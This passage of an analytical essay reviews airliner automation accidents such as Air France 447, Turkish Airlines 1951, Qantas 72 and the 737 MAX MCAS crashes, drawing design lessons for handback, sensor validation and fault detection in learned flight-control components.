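The BEA had crew reports and recorded data for thirteen other flights on which an A330 or A340 lost its speed readings or displayed wrong ones in cruise. The autopilot disconnected and the control law changed to alternate on all thirteen. Nine crews heard the stall warning. The longest continuous loss of valid speed readings lasted 3 minutes 20 seconds, compared with at most 61 seconds for any display on Air France 447. All thirteen crews kept control. Five deliberately descended after a stall warning, and the other eight held their altitude within about 1,000 feet.

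None of the thirteen crews applied the unreliable airspeed procedure, which tells them to switch off the autopilot, autothrust and flight directors and, if the flight is in danger, to set a known pitch and thrust from memory. Four crews did not recognise that their airspeed was unreliable. Seven switched an autopilot back on during the event, two of them while two airspeed readings agreed but were both wrong. Many of the crews whose statements the BEA compared had thought the stall warning was false.

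The crew of Air France 447 were therefore typical in not using the procedure and in distrusting the warning, but their long climb was unusual. Their violent first pull had a precedent. In 2003, both pilots of a TAM A330 with at least two iced probes pulled up, one of them as far as the stick would go, and the nose rose to 13 degrees. But they pushed down hard whenever the stall warning sounded, and the aircraft stayed within 600 feet of its altitude.

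Before the accident, Air France, Airbus and the authorities knew about such events but considered the procedure sufficient protection as long as no aircraft strayed far from its flight path. The good outcomes hid the fact that crews were not using the procedure. Thirteen events without a loss are also weak evidence of safety, because the true loss rate could still be as high as about one in five at 95% confidence. The sample contains only events with enough data to study.

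### Startle and surprise

Startle is a reflex. A sudden loud noise makes a person blink and tense up within a fraction of a second, and the effect on movement fades within seconds. Surprise occurs when events do not fit what a person expected, with or without a noise, and it can last until the person finds an explanation that fits. Accident reports often use the words interchangeably, and the BEA uses "startle effect" for both.

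The timeline helps to separate startle from surprise. The alarm may well have startled the pilot flying, and a reflex could explain an abrupt input in the first seconds, but not a nose still held high a minute later. The BEA found the first pull fairly easy to understand, but found it much harder to understand why the pilot kept pulling. Surprise, along with the misleading displays, more likely explains that persistence.

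Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, tested whether pilots still respond as they were trained to when an event surprises them. They gave 18 airline pilots three abnormal events from their regular training: a stall, a low-level wind shear and an engine failure on take-off. Each pilot faced the events both in the familiar training form and unexpectedly. Nearly all the pilots responded correctly and alike in the familiar form, but their responses to the unexpected events were less appropriate and varied widely.

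*The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman et al., 2017) reports a similar effect. Twenty airline pilots recovered from a stall in a moving simulator, once when they expected it and once when they did not. When the stall was unexpected, they had significantly more trouble following the recovery steps they had practised. The result is relevant to any handback of control, because a pilot may know the correct action and still fail to take it.

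Both experiments probably understate the problem, because the pilots knew they were in a simulator with researchers watching, and they had working speed displays. Both samples are too small to give a reliable estimate of how much a surprise degrades performance.

The copilots of Air France 447 had practised the unreliable airspeed exercise in a simulator within the previous six months, but at low altitude and without fault messages. In the accident, a stream of fault messages appeared at 35,000 feet, and neither pilot connected them with the unreliable airspeed procedure. Their stall practice had also been at low altitude, and they had expected the warning. The pilot flying added thrust and raised the nose, which resembles how pilots typically learned to respond to a stall warning near the ground, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the accident.

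Training can improve on this. In a second experiment, *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), Landman and colleagues had two groups of ten pilots practise controllability problems in an unfamiliar aircraft model. One group practised in a predictable order. The other practised varied, unpredictable problems and did better afterwards on a new and surprising one. The groups were small, and because the test came soon after the practice, the study cannot show how long the benefit lasts.

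EASA also commissioned research from the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, which published it as *Startle Effect Management* in 2018. In the study, pilots learned a short routine for regaining composure and then checking the situation before acting. When Landman and colleagues later tested a similar routine, the pilots who had learned it made better decisions, but their immediate reactions tended to be worse. A calming routine seems to help once the aircraft is stable, but during the first ten seconds of Air France 447 it might have taken the pilots' attention away from flying.

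### Crew, training, displays or design

French courts have drawn opposite conclusions from this evidence. In April 2023 a lower court acquitted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter. It found errors of "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies and fined each €225,000, the maximum. AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) quotes the court as holding them "solely and entirely responsible". The presiding judge said the lower court had overlooked the causal chain within which the pilots acted.

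Airbus and Air France said they would appeal to France's highest court. In its statement *AF447 Flight* (2026), Airbus argues that the judgment contradicts both the investigating judges' 2019 decision to dismiss the case and the acquittal. CNA's *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash* (2026) reports that any further appeal will deal with points of law, and no longer with what happened in the cockpit.

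The evidence for blaming the pilot's handling is strong. The BEA simulated the flight up to just after the continuous stall warning began. With no inputs from the pilot flying, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, but its pitch and altitude would have changed little. The pilot did not need to correct the pitch, and his inputs took the aircraft out of safe flight.

But the prosecutors' case concerned failures before the disconnection, namely poor training and a failure to follow up earlier incidents. The copilots had never trained in manual flying at high altitude. *Brazilian Grieving Father Still Seeks Justice After Airbus, Air France Guilty Verdict* reports that an AP investigation found Airbus had known of problems with this type of probe since at least 2002. Air France began modifying its fleet two days before the crash. In *Crash du vol AF447* (2026), France's main pilots'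 union welcomed the conviction, and it told AP that blaming the pilots alone would be unacceptable.

The pilots' handling explains why this aircraft crashed and thirteen others did not, but not why none of the fourteen crews used the procedure intended as a safeguard. When no crew applies a procedure under real conditions, the fault lies in training, in the displays that should prompt it, or in both. The appeal court's causal chain therefore fits the BEA's evidence better than an account that begins with the pilot's first pull on the sidestick. The word "solely" fits the evidence less well, since thirteen crews met the same failure with similar displays and landed safely.

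### Handing back from a learned system

A learned controller with a monitor for unfamiliar conditions could easily reproduce this accident. If the controller disconnects when the monitor's similarity score falls below a threshold, the pilots have to take over unexpectedly, in unfamiliar conditions, and the only explanation they get is that the score was too low.

Designers often ask how long a person needs to take over. In Eriksson and Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), 26 drivers in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control of an automated car when nothing urgent was happening. They only had to start driving again, which is easier than understanding a fault. On Air France 447, the pilot flying took the controls almost at once and the monitoring pilot named the loss of speed after 11 seconds, but after 46 seconds neither understood the situation.

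A usable requirement compares two times:

T_safe > T_crew

T_crew is the time that slow, surprised crews need to reach the correct action, for instance the 95th percentile in simulator trials with unannounced handbacks. T_safe is how long the aircraft stays within its limits after handback. Engineers would have to calculate T_safe both for a pilot who does nothing and for one who makes a plausible mistake. The A330 would have passed the test with no pilot inputs, at least for the 49 seconds that the BEA could simulate. With the inputs the pilot actually made, T_safe was at most 46 seconds, which was shorter than T_crew.

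An earlier warning would give the crew more time to prepare or leave the area. On some of the thirteen other flights, the measured air temperature began to rise before the speed readings became wrong, and it rose by 10 to 20 degrees over the course of the event. A monitor for a learned system should likewise report a falling score while the controller still works. This would not help if the score dropped suddenly, as it would if a sensor failed outright.

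When the autopilot disconnected, the pilots needed to know three things: their speed readings were unreliable, their attitude display was good, and holding a known pitch and thrust would keep them safe. Several computers had detected the speed problem, but each reported only its own loss of function. The BEA asked EASA to study a dedicated warning for such cases.

This is harder for a learned system, because a similarity score doesn't show what caused it. The camera network from the first section could give a low score because of glare, faint markings or a runway that wasn't in its training data. Its designers would need separate checks on the inputs, such as image brightness or agreement between the camera and satellite position. The message could then read "camera and satellite position disagree, localizer good", which a pilot can act on. When none of these checks explains a low score,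 the message should state that the cause is unknown and give the crew a safe pitch and thrust to hold.

Control also should not come and go, as the flight director bars did, when the monitored value s hovers near its threshold. Engineers usually prevent this with two thresholds: the system drops out when s falls below a and becomes available again only after s has stayed above a higher value b for some time τ. On Air France 447 the bars returned four times in the first 42 seconds, for 4, 10, 1 and 53 seconds. A waiting time of 15 seconds would have suppressed the first three returns. It would only have delayed the fourth, which would have come 11 seconds after the continuous stall warning began, with a target to climb. The system therefore also needs a rule that guidance comes back only when a pilot selects both it and its target. The BEA asked EASA to review the flight director along these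 lines.

Handing control back to the pilot fails if T_safe is shorter than T_crew, which is common near the ground, or if the pilot has lost the same information as the machine. Ice cut off the autopilot's speed data and the pilots' speed displays at the same time. Low sun or heavy rain can similarly obscure the view of both a camera and the person meant to take over from it. Two copilots without the captain were a weaker fallback than a full crew, and a single pilot on a long cruise would be weaker still.

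In such cases the automation should keep doing something simple until a pilot accepts control. On Air France 447 the inertial units, which sense attitude without measuring the outside air, were still working. An autopilot using them would have needed to hold the wings level, the pitch near its cruise value and the thrust fixed for about a minute, until the airspeed readings returned. It would also have controlled the roll, the task that absorbed the pilot flying. In a learned system, this reduced mode should be conventional code that uses sensors the failed component does not. A later section covers switching to such a backup.

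The objection to this design is that someone must decide in advance which sensors to trust. If the inertial units had been faulty instead, an autopilot that stayed connected would have steered the aircraft using false attitude readings while the crew believed it was helping. Disconnecting at least alerts the crew to the failure, whereas on Turkish Airlines 1951 the automation stayed on.

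## Automation fed false sensor data: Turkish Airlines 1951, XL Airways 888T and Qantas 72

On Turkish Airlines 1951, the automation worked as designed, but the autothrottle was acting on a height reading that was wrong by nearly 2,000 feet. Airliners carry two or three of most sensors so that computers can compare the readings and reject a false one. All three aircraft in this section had at least one working sensor of the type that failed, but false data still reached the controls.

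### A landing at 2,000 feet

Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800, was approaching Amsterdam on 25 February 2009 when its left radio altimeter showed −8 feet. The Dutch Safety Board (2010) found that the autothrottle reduced thrust as if the aircraft were about to touch down. Four crew members and five passengers died in the crash, and 120 people were injured.

The rule behind this is sensible on a normal landing. When the radio altimeter reads less than 27 feet with the flaps out, the autothrottle enters a mode called "retard flare" and closes the thrust levers. The autothrottle took its height from the left altimeter and did not use the right one, which was working. A computer can also treat a reading of −8 feet as plausible, because a radio altimeter can show a few feet below zero when the aircraft is on the runway.

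According to a timeline from the Dutch investigation, printed in AeroSafety World (2010), the mode engaged at about the time the aircraft left 2,000 feet, shortly after 10:24. Air traffic control had brought the flight in high and close to the runway, so it had speed and height to lose, and idle thrust looked right. The speed fell below the selected 144 knots at 10:25:23, at 750 feet, and the stick shaker operated 24 seconds later, at 460 feet. In between, the aircraft descended at about 725 feet a minute, almost exactly the normal rate on a glide slope. The autopilot was raising the nose to stay on the glide slope, as the Flight Safety Foundation explains, so the missing thrust did not show in the flight path.

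The mode annunciator showed RETARD, which the 737 also displays in an ordinary idle descent, so the label had the same weakness as HOLD on Asiana 214. Dekker's *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (2009), written for the Dutch Safety Board, treats the accident as an "automation surprise" and discusses pilots' "buggy mental models" of the automation.

According to Albright, Boeing knew that a faulty radio altimeter could set off the mode in flight but reasoned that the cockpit had more than enough warnings for the crew. Radio altimeter faults were the most common maintenance complaint at Turkish Airlines, and this aircraft had entered the mode early on two previous flights. Both crews landed safely, but those landings were weak evidence for Boeing's reasoning, as were the safe flights with iced probes before Air France 447. The Dutch investigators also faulted the accident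 crew for missing or dismissing signs that they should go around, and the evidence supports that criticism.

When two altimeters read −8 and 1,950 feet, comparing them shows that one is wrong, but not which. On Turkish Airlines 1951, that would have been enough to keep the autothrottle from closing the thrust levers. If an autothrottle wrongly leaves the levers open at touchdown, the pilot closes them by hand, but if it wrongly closes them on the approach, the aircraft may stall. Because the second error is so much more dangerous, the computer should close the levers only when both altimeters agree. The autothrottle acted on one altimeter, just as MCAS acted on one sensor at a time.

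### Two frozen vanes against one

With three sensors, a computer can take a vote, commonly by using the median, the middle of the three readings. If one sensor is wrong, the median is still either a good reading or a value between two good ones. Computers usually also have a monitor that discards any sensor whose reading stays too far from the others.

This protection assumes that at most one sensor is wrong. On 27 November 2008, two were wrong on an Airbus A320 of XL Airways Germany, which crashed into the sea off Perpignan. The crew was flying a set of checks before the aircraft went back to its owner at the end of its lease. Workers had rinsed dust off the aircraft without properly shielding the angle-of-attack sensors, and water had entered at least two of the three, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of BEA's *Accident on 27 November 2008 off the coast of Canet-Plage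 (66)* (2010). The water froze. Sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving at 32,000 feet and stayed in the same positions until the end of the flight, according to the accident summary *XL AIRWAYS Germany* (2008).

Later, at a relatively low altitude, the crew slowed the aircraft until the computers should have stopped it from stalling. The two frozen sensors had disabled that protection, according to *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008*. The crew kept slowing, stalled the aircraft and did not recover. All seven people aboard died. In *Hands across the sea* (2011), BEA investigators wrote that the crew was demonstrating the protections rather than checking them. A crew checking a function plans for its failure by setting a speed at which to abandon the check and leaving enough height to recover.

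The figures below are illustrative and do not come from the A320. Sensors 1 and 2 freeze at 4.0° and 4.2°. The monitor discards any sensor that reads more than 3° from the median, and the computers then average the other two. The protection should act at 11°, and the wing stalls at 15°.

| True angle | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Sensor 3 | Median | Angle the computers use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1° | 4.0° | 4.2° | 4.1° | 4.1° | 4.1° |
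| 7.0° | 4.0° | 4.2° | 7.0° | 4.2° | 4.2° |
| 8.0° | 4.0° | 4.2° | 8.0° | 4.2° | 4.1°, with sensor 3 discarded |
| 11.0° | 4.0° | 4.2° | 11.0° | n/a | 4.1°, and the protection does not act |
| 15.0° | 4.0° | 4.2° | 15.0° | n/a | 4.1°, and the wing stalls |

By the third row, the monitor has rejected the only working sensor. The other two are frozen but continue to agree to within 0.2°, so they appear to be working. They agree because each holds the last true value it measured, and in steady flight that value is nearly the same for both.

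A shared cause can make such failures much more likely. Suppose each vane fails unnoticed on one flight in 10,000. If the failures are independent, two of the three vanes fail on the same flight about three times in 100 million flights. If 1% of failures have a cause that also affects a second vane, such as water from the same hose, this happens on about one flight in a million, roughly thirty times as often. Adding a fourth vane of the same type, rinsed by the same workers, would help much less than it would if failures were independent.

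Frozen vanes can also trigger the protection when the aircraft is flying normally. In November 2014 an Airbus A321 took off from Bilbao in rain with 109 people aboard. According to the German Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation, the flight recorder showed sensor 1 stuck at 4.2° from eight minutes after take-off, and a second sensor froze soon afterwards. The protection acts at a lower angle as the aircraft's Mach number rises, so during the climb the limit fell to the frozen readings. The computers lowered the nose, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew stopped the descent. Pen Test Partners, a security firm, points out that at a lower altitude the pilots would have had much less height in which to recover.

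The two cases call for conflicting designs. If the computers had used the highest of the three angles, the XL Airways crew would have had their protection. But a false high reading from one sensor could then make the computers push the nose down.

### Spikes 1.2 seconds apart

When all three angle-of-attack values were consistent, the A330's flight control computers used the average of sensors 1 and 2 rather than the median of all three. Averaging helps in a sideslip, when vanes on opposite sides of the nose err in opposite directions and the errors largely cancel. But one extreme value can distort an average. If sensor 1 sends 50° while the other two correctly send 2°, the average of sensors 1 and 2 would be 26°, an angle at which any airliner wing has stalled, while the median would be 2°.

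Airbus used a time filter to handle extreme values. If sensor 1 or 2 differed sharply from the other two, the computers ignored the live readings and used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds, long enough for a brief spike to pass. But if a second spike arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ran out, the computers included it in the average.

On 7 October 2008, Qantas 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth when one of its three units that process air and inertial data began to send short bursts of false values, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's (ATSB) *In-flight upset* (2011). Many of these arose when the unit's processor combined the value of one quantity with the label of another, and the unit sent the false air data to other systems as valid. The autopilot disconnected two seconds after the false values began, and the captain flew by hand. Because his own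 speed and altitude displays were fluctuating, he used the standby instruments and the first officer's display.

Two minutes after the first spike, the computers commanded a pitch-down. The nose dropped to 8.4° below the horizon, and people without seat belts hit the ceiling. The captain pulled back at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds, and it lost 690 feet before he returned it to its altitude. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the twelve crew members were injured, twelve of them seriously. The crew landed at Learmonth, on the coast of Western Australia.

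The computers identified the bad data, but then resumed using the sensor they had just rejected without checking it again. Airbus had reviewed, simulated and tested the design in 1991 and 1992, but the ATSB found that none of this work revealed the weakness. Engineers had considered spikes, but had not fully considered the effects of frequent spikes from one unit.

The ATSB judged that the event met the certification rules. It classed the effect as hazardous rather than catastrophic, and the usual limit for hazardous effects is one in 10 million flight hours. This was the only known case in over 28 million hours, but with a single event the true rate could be above the limit, as high as one in 6 million hours at 95% confidence. The data-spike fault had occurred three times in 128 million hours of unit operation, and one of the three led to a pitch-down. The low rate was therefore due more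 to the fault being rare than to the filter. Airbus redesigned the algorithm, and the maker of the unit agreed to improve its self-tests.

### The A320 flight computers in 2025

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down in smooth air at 35,000 feet and lost about 100 feet while the autopilot stayed on. NTSB Reports' *Gulf Of America, GM* (2025), an unofficial copy of the investigators' preliminary findings, lists minor injuries to four flight attendants and 18 passengers. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* reports that JetBlue traced the event to one of the aircraft's two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) and replaced it.

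Four weeks later Airbus told operators to change the software or hardware of every A320-family aircraft with the latest ELAC standard, and regulators required the change before the aircraft could carry passengers again. The order covered some 6,000 aircraft, about 60% of those in service, according to Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025). Most only needed to go back to the previous software, but about 1,000 older ones needed a hardware change.

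Airbus's (2025) explanation was that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". A high-energy particle can flip a bit in a chip from 0 to 1 or the reverse, which engineers call a single event upset. Investigators have not established that this happened on the JetBlue flight. The Belgian solar research centre SIDC notes in *Single Event Upset* that no burst of solar protons was under way that day, so a cosmic ray is the more plausible source. It also reports that Airbus reached its conclusion by ruling out other scenarios on a test simulator. This is reasonable evidence that the software was vulnerable, but weaker evidence about what happened to the computer on the JetBlue flight.

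EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July, calls an ELAC malfunction a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention radiation. Passengers suing JetBlue, Airbus and the computer's maker, Thales, dispute the radiation account, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. They point to the French notice, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, which reports that the pitch-down occurred at a probable switchover between ELACs. Both accounts could be true, because corrupted data in one computer could cause a switchover.

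If a flipped bit was the cause, the fault arose inside the computer, after any comparison of the sensors, so the defence is to compare computers. In a common design, three channels do the same calculation and a voter takes the majority result, so an upset in one channel has no effect. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, describes a further defence from his own work on the Airbus A380's landing gear. The software kept three copies of every critical value, one of them with all its bits inverted, and used two to repair the third. Daniels, who helped write the industry's main software standard, guesses that the new ELAC software added a function that the other channels did not check.

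A learned component need not be more vulnerable to changed bits than conventional software. Its weights are frozen, so a computer can recalculate a checksum over them every few seconds and restore a clean copy if a bit has changed. Its intermediate results need the same protection as any other program's.

### What a network does with a false reading

Sensor faults are a harder problem for a learned component, because nobody decides how much it relies on each sensor. Suppose engineers train a network to estimate height from the left and right radio altimeters, h_L and h_R, and it learns the simple formula

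h = w·h_L + (1 − w)·h_R

In the training flights both altimeters work and give nearly the same number, so every value of w, the weight on the left altimeter, fits the data equally well. The value the network learns depends on chance factors such as its starting weights. When the left altimeter shows −8 feet and the right one 1,950, a network with w = 0.5 gives 971 feet, one with w = 0.9 gives 188 feet, and one with w = 1 gives −8 feet and begins to land. All three would have scored the same on any test with working altimeters.

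A real network may fuse twenty sensors, with no single weight w to look up, and its reliance on the left altimeter may vary with speed or flap setting. On Turkish Airlines 1951, investigators could trace the fault from the altimeter through the 27-foot rule to the thrust levers. With a network, they could rerun the flight with the −8-foot reading corrected and see whether the thrust command changed. That would show that the altimeter mattered, but not which other conditions would produce the same result. If several inputs were abnormal at once, their effects would not simply add up, and there might be no unique way to determine how much each contributed.

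Engineers can reduce this problem by feeding the network faulty inputs during training and testing. With twenty sensors and three types of fault (frozen, spiking and offset), there are 60 single faults and 1,710 combinations of faults in two sensors. A simulator can run all of these in many flight conditions. But this method covers only the faults that someone thought of, and Airbus had not anticipated repeated spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

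A network's confidence is a poor guide to whether its input is wrong. Many networks turn an internal score z into a probability with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Suppose a network that judges whether the aircraft is in the last moments before touchdown has learned z = (27 − h)/5, where h is the height in feet. It gives a probability of 80% at 20 feet, 99.9% at −8 feet and practically 100% at −500 feet, an impossible height. Its confidence rises as the input moves away from the dividing line between the two answers, even when the input is unlike anything in the training data.

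### Checking inputs and detecting unfamiliar ones

Input validation means testing the data before the component uses them. The simplest tests check whether each reading, taken alone, is within a possible range, changes at a possible rate and changes at all. These tests would have caught the spikes on Qantas 72, most of which the existing filter also caught. They would probably have missed the −8 feet on Turkish Airlines 1951, which is a normal reading for an aircraft on a runway. They might also have missed the frozen vanes on XL Airways 888T during smooth cruise, when even a working vane barely moves.

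A better test for those two accidents compares different kinds of sensor, using the lift formula to check the angle-of-attack vanes against the airspeed. In level flight at a fixed weight and flap setting, the angle of attack has to rise by a known amount as the speed V falls. Suppose that the vanes freeze at 4° at 200 knots and that this wing gives no lift at −2°. The wing is then 6° above its zero-lift angle, and at a lower speed it must be 6 × (200/V)² degrees above it. At 163 knots the true angle is 7°, which is 3° more than the frozen vanes show. With the limits in the table above, the protection should act at 136 knots and the wing stalls at about 119. A check with a tolerance of 3° would therefore give its alarm about 27 knots before the protection was due. The check needs a correct airspeed, however, so it would have been useless with the iced probes of Air France 447.

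Engineers cannot write such an equation for every input. For a camera image, they need a statistical detector of the kind already described, and setting any such detector to give fewer false alarms makes it miss more unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs are both normally distributed with the same spread, and their averages are three standard deviations apart, which is a good separation. A threshold that gives a false alarm on 5% of familiar inputs then misses 9% of unfamiliar ones. Cutting false alarms to 1% raises misses to 25%, and cutting them to 0.1% raises misses to 54%. An airline would hardly accept a false alarm on one approach in twenty, and crews who met one that often would learn to ignore it.

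Any measured miss rate, like the camera network's error rate, holds only for conditions like those in the test. A detector that scores each sensor separately would also miss the pair of altimeter readings on Turkish Airlines 1951, because −8 and 1,950 feet both occur on every flight and only the combination is unusual.

Detection then has to lead to some action. *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for small city aircraft that compares the position from satellite navigation with positions from a laser scanner and an inertial unit. If they differ too much, it alerts the pilot and recommends another sensor. The scenario assumes that the laser scanner and the inertial unit are more reliable than satellite navigation. That is reasonable between tall buildings, where satellite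 signals reflect off walls, but on XL Airways 888T the trusted pair of sensors was the faulty one.

The team also checked a formal model of the assistant and pilot with software that searches for sequences of events that violate a requirement. When the pilot did not answer the alert, the software found a violation in two steps. The bad sensor stayed in use even though the assistant had judged it unreliable and a reliable one was available. To fix this, the designers let the assistant switch sensors by itself after five seconds, but only if the error falls within a range they call "safety".

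For smaller errors, the assistant learns from the pilot's answers, unlike the fixed networks considered so far. When the pilot rejects an alert, that alert becomes less likely the next time. This would reduce nuisance alarms, but it could also suppress alerts about a fault that crews had grown used to, such as the radio altimeter faults at Turkish Airlines. The design limits this danger because the assistant always alerts the pilot to errors in the "safety" range, whatever it has learned, though someone still has to decide where that range begins.

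## Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302: a system with authority the pilots did not know about

On Turkish Airlines 1951 and XL Airways 888T, false readings disrupted systems that airline pilots knew, an autothrottle and a stall protection. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a false reading set off the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which Boeing had left out of the pilots' manuals. MCAS could move the horizontal stabilizer without any action by the pilots, and it could move it again five seconds after they had corrected it. Lion Air 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. Ethiopian Airlines 302 crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, on 10 March 2019, killing all 157.

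### Why Boeing added MCAS and how it worked

The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, the 737 NG, and Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward. At high angles of attack the engine casings push the nose up, so the pilot can raise it further with a lighter pull on the column. US rules require a heavier pull near a stall and in tight turns. The FAA (2020) concluded in its *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* that the aircraft would not meet those rules without MCAS.

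Boeing used the stabilizer to restore the feel. When the stabilizer moves toward nose-down, the column feels heavier because the pilot has to pull harder to hold the same attitude. MCAS moved it this way when the autopilot was off, the flaps were fully up and the measured angle of attack was above a threshold that varied with Mach number. The stabilizer moved at 0.27 degrees a second, by an amount that depended on the angle of attack and the Mach number. The largest single move was 2.5 degrees, which took about nine seconds and used about 15% of the stabilizer's 17.1-degree range. When the angle of attack fell again, MCAS moved the stabilizer back. Airliners seldom fly in the conditions MCAS was designed for, so with accurate sensors it would hardly ever have operated.

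Only one of the two flight control computers ran MCAS on any flight, and it read only the angle-of-attack sensor on its own side. The left computer ran MCAS on the first flight after each power-up, and the two then alternated from flight to flight, according to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' final report on Lion Air 610. A faulty left sensor could therefore trigger MCAS on one flight but not on the next.

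Pilots could stop MCAS and reverse it with thumb switches on the control wheel, which move the stabilizer electrically. When they released the switch, a five-second delay began. If the measured angle of attack was still too high at the end of it, MCAS made a new move. KNKT explains that this design assumed crews would trim the aircraft fully back to neutral each time. Suppose each MCAS move takes the stabilizer d degrees toward nose-down and the pilot then trims it back by p degrees. After n rounds the stabilizer is

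n(d − p)

degrees from where it started. Boeing limited d to 2.5 but put no limit on n. If a pilot trims back only one degree after each full move, the stabilizer is 9 degrees out of position after six rounds. A pilot who never touched the switch would have received a single move, so a short, incomplete correction could do more harm than none.

### How MCAS grew, and who heard about it

MCAS originally covered a narrower range of speeds. During preliminary design, Boeing found that the new engines pitched the nose up at high angles of attack and medium Mach numbers, according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). In March 2016 Boeing decided to revise MCAS to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall at low Mach numbers too. The stabilizer has less effect at low speed, so MCAS has to move it farther there, and the 2.5-degree maximum applies at low Mach.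 The revision therefore probably increased the largest movement MCAS could command, and it extended MCAS to the speeds at which an airliner climbs after take-off.

Boeing reassessed the hazard by having pilots evaluate the revised function in a motion simulator, and kept its rating for a false activation at "major", the second-lowest of four severity classes. The test reproduced a stabilizer movement at the rate and duration of an MCAS move. Boeing never tested repeated MCAS activations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). An aviation blog, Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019), argues that repetition gave a malfunctioning MCAS unlimited authority, which should have been rated "hazardous", the next class up. The formula above supports that argument, because Boeing had assessed only the case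 n = 1.

The Indonesian investigators also found that Boeing had not submitted required documents and that the FAA had not overseen the design adequately, the Los Angeles Times reported. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026), drawing on the US House committee's investigation of the 737 MAX, reports that Boeing employees acting as the FAA's representatives did much of the safety analysis and that FAA managers overruled their own engineers who raised concerns.

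Airline pilots' manuals and training did not cover MCAS. KNKT told the victims' families that this had made it harder for crews to respond properly, according to The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019). Barkett and colleagues connect the design to Boeing's aim of certifying the MAX as a variant of the existing 737, which could spare airlines the cost of extra simulator training.

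One argument for not telling pilots about MCAS is that they already had a checklist for a runaway stabilizer. It ends with switching off power to the trim motor, which works whatever caused the movement. The crew who flew the Lion Air aircraft the day before the accident did this and landed safely. The FAA concluded from their flight that an average crew with no prior knowledge of MCAS could handle the failure.

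But one success is weak evidence, compatible at 95% confidence with any success rate above 5%. The failure was also hard to recognise. An older function, speed trim, often moves the stabilizer by itself during take-off and climb, so pilots were used to seeing the trim wheels turn. MCAS stopped whenever the pilot trimmed, so the movement came in separate bursts. After the accidents, Boeing reworded the checklist to cover any stabilizer movement that does not suit the flight conditions, whether or not it is continuous.

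### Three flights with the same fault

On 28 October 2018, engineers in Denpasar replaced the Lion Air aircraft's left angle-of-attack sensor because speed and altitude readings kept disappearing from the captain's display. The old sensor had an intermittent break in its wiring, which the aircraft's computers can detect and flag. A repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement, which read about 21° too high, and the computers accepted its readings as valid. An installation test should have caught the error, but KNKT could not establish that the engineer had done the test properly. He supplied photographs as proof, but some showed a different aircraft and another dated from before the new sensor had arrived.

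The aircraft flew to Jakarta that night and crashed on its next flight. The table compares those two flights with Ethiopian 302. The details of the first and third flights come from the NTSB, which took them from the preliminary accident reports.

| | Lion Air, 28 October | Lion Air 610, 29 October | Ethiopian 302, 10 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left sensor's reading above the right | About 20° | About 20° | 59° |
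| First nose-down move after flap retraction | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Crew's first correction | Nose-up trim | Nose-up trim, and flaps out again | Partial nose-up trim |
| Trim cutout switches | Off, on, then off for good | Not used | Off after the second move, later apparently on again |
| Outcome | Landed at Jakarta | Crashed about 11 minutes after take-off | Crashed shortly after take-off |

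On the first flight, the crew corrected several stabilizer movements before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain then used the cutout switches, which disconnect the trim motor. When he switched the motor back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he switched it off again and the crew trimmed by hand wheel for the rest of the flight. In the maintenance log they reported that the speed and altitude displays disagreed and that a warning light for the column's artificial feel had come on, but did not mention the stabilizer. An engineer in Jakarta flushed an air data module, cleaned a connector and released the aircraft at 2:30 in the morning. The next crew flew with the same faulty sensor, and nobody had told them that the cutout switches had stopped the problem.

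On Lion Air 610, the stick shaker began at rotation and the crew's speed and altitude readings disagreed. About two minutes after take-off, the flaps reached the fully up position and MCAS moved the stabilizer for the first time. The stabilizer indicator fell from 6.1 to 3.8 units, where each unit is one degree and zero is fully nose-down. Eight seconds into the move, the captain asked for the flaps to be extended again. MCAS can't act with the flaps out, so for the next two and a half minutes the crew faced only slower or shorter automatic inputs. Then the flaps went back up. The voice recorder picked up no discussion of this, and nothing in the pilots' training would have taught them that extending the flaps disabled MCAS.

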